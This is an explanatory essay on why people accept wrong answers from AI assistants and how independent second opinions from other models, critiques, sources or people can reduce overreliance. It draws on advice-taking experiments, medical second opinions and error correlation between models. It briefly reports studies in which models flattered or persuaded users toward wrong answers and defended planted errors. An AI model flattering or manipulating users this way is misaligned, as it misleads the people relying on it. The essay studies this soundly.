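# Building independent second opinions into conversations with AI assistants

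## Why people adopt wrong answers and what a second opinion can change

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that replies to questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which builds text by predicting likely next words. People often act on its wrong replies, which read much like its right ones. A second opinion is a judgement on the same question from another source, which the user sees in addition to the assistant's reply (the first answer). It can be another model's answer, a critique of the first answer, or links to relevant web pages. Whether it helps depends on how users respond, because people who learn to doubt an assistant's wrong answers may also start to doubt its right ones.

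### One wrong answer and three possible checks

In August 2025, news outlets reported that the Spanish influencer Mery Caldass and her partner had missed a flight to Puerto Rico. According to NDTV, Caldass had asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa, and the reply was no. This was correct but incomplete, because Spain belongs to the US Visa Waiver Program, whose travellers need no visa but must apply online for an ESTA, an electronic travel authorization, before they board. The couple had booked flights and hotels but had no ESTA.

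With luck, a second answer from another model would have mentioned the ESTA, and the mismatch would have prompted the couple to look for the reason. A model with the same gap would have given another "no" and probably left them more certain. A critique would have pointed out that the reply covered only visas and that visa-free travellers may still need permission to board. A source link could have led to the US government's own page, USAGov's *Visa Waiver Program and ESTA application*, which explains that travellers must get the authorization before the trip. The link would have helped only if Caldass had opened it and read that far.

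In other cases, the assistant's answer is plainly false. OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in an international log of AI incidents, describes a marketing strategist who missed a conference because ChatGPT gave him wrong information about his visa.

Caldass drew a sweeping lesson: "Now, I don't trust it" (ARY News, *Spanish couple misses Puerto Rico flight over AI Visa advice*, 2025). The reaction is understandable, but someone who stops believing a chatbot altogether also loses the benefit of its correct answers.

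### Overreliance, underreliance and sycophancy

Overreliance is the share of wrong first answers that the user accepts. If an assistant gives 20 wrong answers and the user accepts 12, overreliance is 60%. Underreliance is the share of right first answers that the user rejects. If the assistant gives 80 right answers and the user rejects 8, underreliance is 10%.

Both terms describe what people do. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reliance, an action that an observer can count, from trust, an attitude that may or may not lead to reliance. So a questionnaire in which users report less trust doesn't show which answers they have stopped accepting.

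Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It feeds overreliance because an answer that repeats the user's own mistake gives them no disagreement to notice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for assigned answers in short chats. Flattery was the tactic that most often accompanied success.

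### Why people accept fluent answers

Psychologists have long found that people give advice too little weight, typically moving only about a third of the way towards the adviser's answer. With AI assistants, people can instead give advice too much weight. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated feature. The researchers chose details that the model in the experiment nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. Across the conditions with no money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Confidence, which only one experiment measured,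 rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

That drop means some participants must have given up answers they knew or could have reached. A stake of ten cents per question made people consult the model less and answer somewhat better, though they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that a ready answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to reply. Their data cannot distinguish this effect from trust in AI or from fluent wording that suppresses doubt.

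Experience corrects this only when people find out they were wrong. In four experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed a series of two-option reasoning questions with an adviser. Those who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a reliable AI adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Those who never saw it followed the wrong adviser 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%. Reliance started high and fell only with evidence of error. The models were instructed to persuade, so they were pushier than the advisers most people meet. But the lack of feedback is realistic, because people mostly ask assistants about things they don't know, and they learn the right answer late (at the check-in desk, say) or never. A second opinion can partly replace that feedback, though it may be wrong too.

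Asking the same assistant again is a poor substitute for an independent second opinion. Liu and colleagues logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who worked with a model full of seeded errors, which are wrong answers planted to count who accepts them. Some heavy over-reliers paused and asked the model a follow-up question, then adopted its response anyway. The model was instructed to defend its errors with plausible reasons, which made the test hard, but even without that instruction, the follow-up answer would have come from the same source that made the mistake.

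### How often it happens

The cleanest measurement comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), in which 359 people attempted seven puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one, chosen at random. This group consulted it on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. In the terms above, overreliance was 79.8% and underreliance was 7.3%.

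People solved 45.8% of the puzzles without the chatbot, 71.0% with it when it was set to be right, and 31.5% with it when it was set to be wrong. Those who had the chatbot were on average 11.7 points more confident than those who didn't, even though half of the available advice was false. Time pressure changed the levels but did not remove the pattern, and neither did payment with feedback on each item in a further experiment. The planted errors were the answers intuition suggests, so overreliance may well be lower where a wrong answer looks odd.

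The problem extends beyond English. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers per language and gave each hard geography questions in English and in their other language. Participants saw only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The researchers then multiplied the rate at which participants relied on emphatic wording by the share of GPT-4o's emphatic replies that were wrong on a multiple-choice exam.

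| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users relied on emphatic wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Emphatic replies that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Product ("overreliance risk") | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The product is a share of all emphatic replies, both right and wrong, so it is much smaller than overreliance as defined above. It also combines results from two different sets of questions, and the models date from 2024, so the ranking is more informative than the levels. Surprisingly, although the models hedged more in Japanese than in English, the same bilingual people relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. More cautious wording therefore does not reliably prevent overreliance. People relied even more on plain replies, which had no marker of certainty, than on emphatic ones.

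### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Take a question with two options, so that a user who rejects a wrong answer lands on the right one. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *o* overreliance and *u* underreliance. The user decides correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, which gives

accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

Now add a second opinion. The first answers stay as they were, overreliance falls by *Do* and underreliance rises by *Du*. Subtract the old accuracy from the new and most terms cancel:

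change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*Do* − *a*·*Du*

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. The second opinion cuts overreliance from 60% to 45% and raises underreliance from 10% to 15%.

| | First answer alone | With second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 68 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 8 | 11 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 79 |

Overreliance fell by 15 percentage points and underreliance rose by only 5, but users still ended up slightly worse off. There were 20 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so the drop in overreliance saved 3 decisions while the rise in underreliance lost 4. Reporting overreliance alone would have made this design look successful.

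Setting the change to zero and solving for the error rate, 1 − *a*, gives the break-even point:

break-even error rate = *Du* / (*Do* + *Du*)

Here the break-even rate is 5 / (15 + 5), or 25%. The design helps if the assistant is wrong more often than that and does harm if it is wrong less often. A design that only lowers trust, so that people reject right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, has *Do* equal to *Du* and a break-even rate of 50%. It does harm with any assistant that is right more than half the time.

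By the same formula, a fixed design helps less as models get better, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers that users could be led to reject. To break even, the fall in overreliance has to be *a*/(1 − *a*) times the rise in underreliance. That ratio is 4 to 1 for an assistant that is right 80% of the time, 9 to 1 at 90% and 19 to 1 at 95%. The model behind the second opinion may improve too, and one that raises fewer false alarms would keep *Du* small. But the designer has to show this with measurements of the current models.

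Accuracy also varies by task within a single model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 19% on very hard academic questions and 98% on short factual ones. Three other tasks were yes-or-no judgments of whether the AI assistant in a transcript behaved suspiciously. The model scored 57.8% on one set of transcripts and 81.7% on each of the other two. If the design in the worked example had the same effects on users in these three tasks, it would raise accuracy by 3.4 points on the first set and lower it by 1.3 points on each of the others.

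Underreliance deserves more attention than it gets, even among users who rarely reject anything. Apply the rates that Shaw and Nave found to an assistant that is right 95 times in 100. Users would accept 4 of its 5 wrong answers, which sounds alarming, and reject about 7 of its 95 right ones, which costs them more. (They might of course come to reject fewer as they got used to a better assistant.)

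### When rejecting a wrong answer is not enough

Most questions people ask an assistant are open-ended, so a user who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one, and often can't. Let *r* be the share of newly rejected wrong answers that the user replaces with a correct one. The gain shrinks to (1 − *a*)·*r*·*Do*, the loss does not change, and the break-even error rate rises to *Du* / (*r*·*Do* + *Du*).

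Two of the experiments suggest a value for *r* when the screen offers no replacement answer. In the film study, participants without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model was wrong on about 31% of items. People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of all items, so people could have corrected roughly 29% of the model's errors. These people were allowed to search the internet and use other AI tools. With *r* at about 0.28, the break-even rate in the worked example rises from 25% to about 54%, and the loss grows from one decision in a hundred to about three in a hundred.

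The effect on *r* depends on the kind of check. A second answer can include the correct one, as can a linked source if the user reads it, and *r* may then be far above what the user could manage alone. A bare warning that the first answer looks doubtful leaves *r* unchanged. Even showing an alternative answer guarantees little, however. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers on the items where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

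Counting only correct decisions ignores the fact that a user in doubt can also hold off. Suppose that acting on a right answer is worth 1, acting on a wrong one is worth −*c*, and holding off is worth 0. If users who reject an answer hold off, the break-even error rate becomes *Du* / (*c*·*Do* + *Du*). In the worked example, this is again 25% when *c* is 1, but about 3% when *c* is 10. So when a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, a design that lowers scores on trivia is worth having. If a second opinion had made Caldass doubtful enough to ask the airline, the couple would have got to Puerto Rico, even if it had not mentioned ESTAs.

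## What second opinions achieve among people and in medicine

Researchers studied second opinions for decades before chatbots existed. Psychologists measured how much people change their answers after seeing another person's, and whether the change makes them more accurate. Medical researchers counted how often a second doctor changes a diagnosis. In breast screening, many health services made a second reading of each image routine.

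### The judge-adviser experiment

The usual laboratory set-up has a "judge", who makes the decision, and an "adviser", who supplies an opinion. The judge gives an estimate, sees the adviser's, and then gives a final one. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) point out in *Does More Advice Help?* that a person deciding with the help of an AI's recommendation is in much the same position as the judge.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 Israeli students for the years of 15 historical events. The computer then showed them each question again, with their own estimate next to one drawn at random from the answers of earlier students. They could revise their estimate or leave it. They earned a small bonus for each final estimate of better than average accuracy, and nobody told them the correct answers. Yaniv measured the adviser's influence with a ratio:

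weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, 1 that the judge adopted it, and 0.5 that the judge moved halfway towards it. One question was what year the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student acting as judge first says 1905, the adviser says 1830, and the student settles on 1885. The weight is (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905), or −20 / −75, which is about 0.27.

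The canal opened in 1869. The student's first estimate was 36 years too late, and the adviser's was worse, at 39 years too early. But the errors were in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled. The final estimate was 16 years out, and a plain average of the two would have been less than two years out. If the adviser had said 1910, any move towards the advice would have made the answer worse.

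### How much weight people give to advice

The students in Yaniv's experiment gave the adviser's answer a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. They stayed close to their own answer (a weight of 0.3 or less) in 58% of decisions, but moved most or all of the way to the adviser's in 22%.

The advisers were about as accurate as the judges, so giving their advice a weight closer to one half would have made sense. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's. The better-informed students, who presumably had more reasons to recall, gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others.

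Even so, one opinion from a random fellow student cut the average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years, or by about a fifth. Yaniv calculated that better weighting would have cut the remaining error by only another 3% to 6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from simply considering another opinion. But this benefit depends on answers that people can average. A traveller who reads in one answer that a permit is required, and in another that it isn't, cannot average the two.

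Another of Yaniv's experiments shows that advice can influence people without helping them. A computer generated the advice by shifting each person's own estimate by 15 to 75 years, half the time towards the truth and half the time away from it. The 76 participants moved roughly 30% of the way towards the advice, but their average error hardly changed (65.6 years before, 63.4 after). An assistant that builds its reply around what the user already believes may have a similar effect.

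Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, examined 143 studies published from 2006 to 2020, starting where the earlier review by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, ended. They confirm that people who estimate quantities discount advice, and that one piece of it still removes about 20% of the error. They also find conditions in which people discount advice less:

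- People choose between options instead of estimating a number.
- They have formed no estimate of their own before they see the advice.
- The adviser sounds confident.

All three are common when someone asks a chatbot a question, which may be why Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers about 80% of the time while Yaniv's students barely changed their answers. The judge-adviser results are therefore a poor guide to how much weight users will give a first answer, but may be more useful for predicting how they respond to a second opinion after accepting the first.

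In three studies, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people made better use of advice when they had no chance to form their own estimate first, though they were less confident in the result. This is some evidence against advising users always to write down their own answer before they ask. However, the people in these studies were combining several human opinions and had no single fluent answer to defer to.

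### More advisers, and agreement that means little

Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, repeated the history task with two, four or eight advisers per question. Average error fell by 27% with two, 28% with four and 33% with eight. A single adviser had reduced error by about 20% in the earlier experiment, so the first two opinions brought most of the gain. *The Benefit of Additional Opinions* (2004), a short review of this research, adds that the gain is smaller when advisers share a bias or their errors are more correlated, because errors in the same direction do not cancel.

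People also underused the advice they received. They tended to disregard the opinions furthest from their own, and in about 40% of cases they kept their first estimate unchanged, although those first estimates were exactly right less than 5% of the time. Whether there were two, four or eight advisers, the median of all the opinions, including the judge's own, was more accurate than the judges' revised answers. A computer can calculate a median without knowing any history, so a fixed rule for combining opinions can be more accurate than the person who reads them.

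Agreement among advisers raises a different problem. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked people to estimate the calories in foods, such as a cup of yogurt, and then showed them three other people's estimates. According to extracts in the blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence*, a line on the screen explained where the estimates came from. On half the trials they were drawn at random from a pool of 100, and on the other half they were the three in the pool closest to the participant's own.

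Advice raised participants' confidence only when the estimates had been picked for being close to their own. Participants chose to bet on their final answer in 58% of those trials and in 42% of the trials with randomly chosen advice, yet they were more accurate with the random advice. This happened even though a label on the screen showed how the opinions had been chosen. In a conference abstract of the same title, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008) stress that participants knew this on each trial.

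A second source's agreement makes an answer more likely to be right only if the source agrees with right answers more often than with wrong ones. Suppose a first answer has an 80% chance of being right, and a second source agrees with right answers 90% of the time and with wrong ones 30% of the time. Out of 100 questions, it agrees with 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so an answer it agrees with has a 92% chance of being right (72 of 78). If it also agrees with wrong answers 90% of the time, it agrees with 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and the chance stays at 80%. The user sees the same agreement in both cases. In the calorie experiment, the pool contained three estimates close to almost any estimate a participant might make, so their agreement was almost no evidence about the calories. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found that high agreement within a panel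 of AIs also encouraged overreliance.

### When a second doctor changes the diagnosis

Medical studies involve real experts and higher stakes than a history quiz, but they usually lack known correct answers to check against. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) looked back at 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to Mayo Clinic in Minnesota in 2009 and 2010. The final diagnosis was the same as the referral diagnosis in 12% of cases, a more precise version of it in 66% and distinctly different in 21%.

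That 21% is not the error rate of primary care, because clinicians refer the patients they are unsure about and may write down a diagnosis they expect a specialist to revise. The specialists also saw the patients later and could order further tests, so some of the changes reflect new information more than better judgement.

When patients seek a second opinion themselves, the diagnosis changes less often. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies and reports that second doctors confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) cites changes in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12% to 69% of cancer cases and, because that range is so wide, draws no firm conclusion about the typical rate.

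Greenfield and colleagues say that discrepancies could have had a major impact in up to 58% of cases. That figure comes from a study of lung cancer patients and is a share of the discrepancies (53 of 91), not of the patients. Jahanzeb gives the same result as 28% of patients, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to seek a second opinion.

A changed diagnosis is also not necessarily a corrected one. Take 100 patients, a diagnosis with two possible answers, and two doctors who are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently:

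| | Second doctor right | Second doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor right | 81 | 9 |
| First doctor wrong | 9 | 1 |

The doctors disagree about 18 patients. Always following the second doctor would change 18% of diagnoses but leave accuracy at 90%, because half of the changes would replace a right answer with a wrong one. A study that only counted changes could therefore make the second opinion look more valuable than it is. The second opinion is useful for identifying doubtful cases. The 18 patients include 9 of the 10 whom the first doctor misdiagnosed, so a further test for all 18 could catch nearly all of the first doctor's errors.

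Few studies have a standard other than the second doctor's word for judging which changes were improvements. All 33 studies in the review by Greenfield and colleagues were observational and had no control patients, and none looked for unintended consequences. A few of the cancer studies that Jahanzeb describes come closer to having such a standard. In a German study of 164 patients with breast or gynaecological cancers, about 35% of the first consultations had not followed treatment guidelines, and the second opinion improved care in 57% of cases. In an American study of breast imaging, the first review had missed 35% of the cancers diagnosed after a second. These results are good evidence that second opinions can correct mistakes, at least among patients who had reason to seek one.

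Other changes are not clearly improvements. In a survey of 238 men with prostate cancer, recommendations for surgery rose from 71% at the first opinion to 91% at the second. They also rose for men with low-risk disease, which doctors can often monitor instead of operating. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review of the research, finds that second opinions may instead reduce the number of spinal operations, though the studies are poor.

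Second doctors are not always independent, either. Jahanzeb cites interviews in which Dutch cancer specialists said they avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring doctor. Patients would have trouble noticing this. Greenfield and colleagues cite an Israeli survey in which 84% of people who had sought a second opinion were satisfied with it, and 91% preferred it to the first. Designers can learn very little about accuracy from satisfaction of this kind.

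### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening uses disagreement in the way the table suggests. Most women screened have no symptoms, and a small tumour is easy to miss on an X-ray, so in many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree, a discussion or a third reader decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Those tests, and cancers found later, eventually show which radiologist was right.

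The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could take over part of this work. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, one radiologist read the rest, and all of them could see the software's assessment. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and made 44% fewer readings.

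Finding more cancers at screening could mean finding more harmless ones, so the trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. In the results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that the AI arrangement was no worse than two radiologists. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. For a second opinion on a chatbot's answers, the equivalent would be catching more errors without raising more false alarms.

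MASAI compared two ways of checking, so it does not show how much a second reader adds to a single reader. The software also differed from an ordinary second reader, because much of its contribution was to sort the examinations so that radiologists did their second readings where cancer was most likely.

### What a chatbot user lacks

Screening has three advantages that a person with two chatbot answers may not have. One is that the readings can be separate. Two radiologists can judge an image without knowing each other's verdict, and the MASAI software scored each image without using a radiologist's opinion, although the radiologists could then see its score. A chatbot product can copy this quite easily by sending the second model the user's question without the first answer. Users lose this separation if they paste the first answer into another chatbot and ask whether it is right. Users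 have also usually read one answer before they see the other, so their own judgement is no longer separate.

Screening programmes also have a rule for settling disagreement. Chatbot users normally have none, and without one a second opinion can leave them no better off. In the table above, a user who picked at random whenever the two sources disagreed would be right 90 times in 100, the same as with the first source alone. With a weaker second source, the user would do worse. If the first source is right 90% of the time and the second 80%, again with independent errors, they disagree on 26 questions in 100, and the first is right on 18 of those. Picking at random would then give the user only 85 correct answers. To do better than always keeping the first answer, the user would have to settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly.

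Radiologists can hope to do that because they are trained for it and can order another test when the image is inconclusive. Chatbot users usually lack this training. They can sometimes look up the answer elsewhere, but they have to recognise that the disagreement matters and know which source would resolve it.

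## Choosing a second source that makes different mistakes

The previous section showed that agreement between two sources means little if they tend to make the same mistakes. Their errors are independent if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and correlated if they make mistakes on the same questions more often than they would by chance. AI models usually have correlated errors.

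### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 two-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the second model contradicts 9 of the first model's 10 wrong answers, like the two doctors in the previous section. If the models are instead wrong together on 6 questions, the second contradicts only 4 of the 10.

| | Independent errors | Wrong together on 6 |
|---|---|---|
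| Both right | 81 | 86 |
| Only the first wrong (error exposed) | 9 | 4 |
| Only the second wrong (false alarm) | 9 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |
| Agreed answers that are right | 98.8% (81 of 82) | 93.5% (86 of 92) |

Correlated errors make agreement between the models less reliable. The models disagree on 8 questions instead of 18, which may look like an improvement. False alarms fall along with exposed errors, so a disagreement still means the first answer is wrong half the time. But agreed answers are wrong 6.5% of the time instead of 1.2%, so a user who stops checking whenever the models agree will accept six wrong answers instead of one.

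The general rule appears in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models are always wrong on the same questions. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the excess. In the example, chance accounts for 1 shared error in 100 and correlation for the other 5, which puts *ρ* at 0.56. If both models have the same error rate *p*, the formula reduces to something easier to use:

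share of errors exposed = (1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*)

With *p* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.56, the share is 0.9 × 0.44, or about 40%.

A second source whose errors have a low correlation with the first model's can still be a poor choice, because it may add many mistakes of its own. If the first model is right 90% of the time, it makes 10 errors in 100 answers. The weaker source in the previous section, right 80% of the time with independent errors, exposes 8 of those 10 but raises 18 false alarms. A model that is right 95% of the time, and whose 5 errors are all among the first model's 10, exposes 5 and raises no false alarms, even though its error correlation with the first model is high, at 0.69. Designers therefore need to know a candidate's accuracy as well as how much its errors overlap with the first model's.

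### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one public leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% among 349 models on another, where random choice would give 13%. Some of this agreement must come from wrong options that would also tempt people. But one pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the models.

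Models from the same company matched more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after controlling for other features. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. This is awkward for designers, who would naturally pair two of the best models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

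overlap = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the worked example, the models agree on 92% of questions and independent models would agree on 82%, so the overlap is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. With two options and equal accuracy, this equals the correlation above. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the overlap rose with accuracy.

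More recent measurements still show the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so pairwise figures understate how often a large group fails together.

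Multiple-choice tests may make a set of models look safer than it is for the open questions people mostly ask assistants. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with answer options, at least one model got each one right. When Chen removed the options, all the models were wrong on 10 of the same questions. With four options and dozens of models, some model will usually guess correctly. However, two models that are both wrong on an open question may give different answers, which would show the user that at least one of them is wrong.

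Another way to express correlation is as a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For *k* models with an average error correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of votes is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, two models are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes, and adding more models can never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors"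 may be defensible readings. But in over half of the mistakes that all nine made, the models called something a contradiction when the human majority did not, which suggests a common bias.

All these averages hide large differences between pairs and tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which scored models on 62 tasks of another kind, reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, and an average of 0.90 among a cluster of other models. The versions and the scoring differed, so neither figure refutes the other, but a designer who had read only one of these studies would misjudge how independent Claude and Gemini are in general.

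### Candidates from least to most independent

A useful first question about any candidate is what it has in common with the source of the first answer.

| Second source | What it shares with the first answer |
|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | The model, the question and the first answer itself |
| Same model, new conversation | The model and the question |
| Another provider's model | The question and probably much of the training data |
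| A model with different documents | The question, and perhaps the model |
| A computed check | The way someone turned the question into a calculation |
| A person | Whatever the person has read or heard about the case |

The order is a rough guide. A badly chosen document can do more harm than a second model, and a person who has just read the first answer may add little.

Asking the same model again may not correct its mistakes. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) retested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 81 trivia questions it had answered wrongly twice. Asking up to three more times corrected 2 of the answers. When the user's message contained the right answer, the model corrected between 75% and 95%, which suggests it usually needed new information. The test deliberately selected persistent errors, and larger models may do better, but *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a similar weakness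 in larger models. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the mistakes in their own output that they could correct when the same mistakes came from someone else. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%.

**Starting a new conversation with the same model** removes the first answer from view. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues that a review in a fresh session should work better because the model's earlier work then comes in as outside material. This may help with slips the model can detect, but it cannot supply a missing fact. In Tran's experiment, a new chat corrected none of the 81 errors.

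An answer can be wrong even if a model repeats it across new conversations. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests that asked models hard science questions 50 times each. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. When it was wrong, a user who opened a second chat to check would usually have got the same mistake.

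**Another provider's model.** Chen measured error correlations for several kinds of pair. The last column of this table gives the result of the formula above for two models that are each right 90% of the time on two-option questions.

| Pair | Error correlation | Errors exposed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, sampled again | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| Different models of similar accuracy | 0.42 | 5.2 |
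| Same provider, mixed easier questions | 0.53 | 4.2 |
| Different providers, mixed easier questions | 0.46 | 4.9 |
| Same provider, harder questions | 0.40 | 5.4 |
| Different providers, harder questions | 0.38 | 5.6 |

Using a different model instead of repeating the same one exposes nearly three times as many errors. Requiring a different provider adds less than one more in ten. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their text. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed the share of false claims that both accepted, which went from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the verdicts and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of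 pair mattered far more than whether the models came from different families.

A different model can still be a much better reviewer. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it solved 52. The same Gemini model and gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, then each accepted or rejected every solution.

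| | Same model | Another family's model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected (of 48) | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) |
| Right solutions rejected (of 52) | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) |
| Rejections that were justified | 69% | 96% |
| Solved after one revision (of 100) | 58 | 64 |

Only the gain with the other family's reviewer, from 52 to 64, was statistically significant. The same-model reviewer caught more errors, but partly because it rejected so many answers. If these rates carried over to 100 answers from an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the same-model reviewer would flag about 4 of the 5 wrong answers and 33 of the 95 right ones, while the other reviewer would flag about 3 wrong and 2 right. The comparison cannot separate the effect of a different family from that of a more skilful reviewer. 16% of the other model's reviews were unreadable and were counted as acceptances, which lowered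 its rejection rates for both right and wrong answers.

AI systems from different providers can differ in how they fail as well as how often. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 novices who made charts with ChatGPT in 60 sessions. When the researchers gave the same 60 opening requests to Gemini and Claude, each system had its own pattern of faults. Models have less room to differ in this way in a one-line factual answer than in a chart.

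**A model with different documents** may have information that the first source lacked. Tran gave four small models one retrieved sentence for each trivia question they had persistently got wrong. The models corrected 67% to 76% of these errors when the sentence contained the answer, but at most 12% (16% under another scoring method) when it did not. Irrelevant sentences also led models to abandon right answers, and in the worst case a model abandoned 70% of them.

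So the documents have to be relevant as well as new. If both assistants search the web, they may find the same page at the top of the results and repeat its error. A designer can reduce this risk by giving the second assistant a separate collection of documents, such as official guidance or a company's own records.

A calculator, a date lookup or a program that runs proposed code can provide a useful check because it produces its result differently from a language model and is unlikely to repeat the model's mistakes. But if the assistant writes the formula, the formula will include any misunderstanding of the question. Lee and colleagues give the example of an analysis for a film investor that used total revenue where return on investment was needed, so the advice could be poor even if the arithmetic was correct. They also point out that a chart generated by the assistant is both an output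 that needs checking and the evidence users have for checking it.

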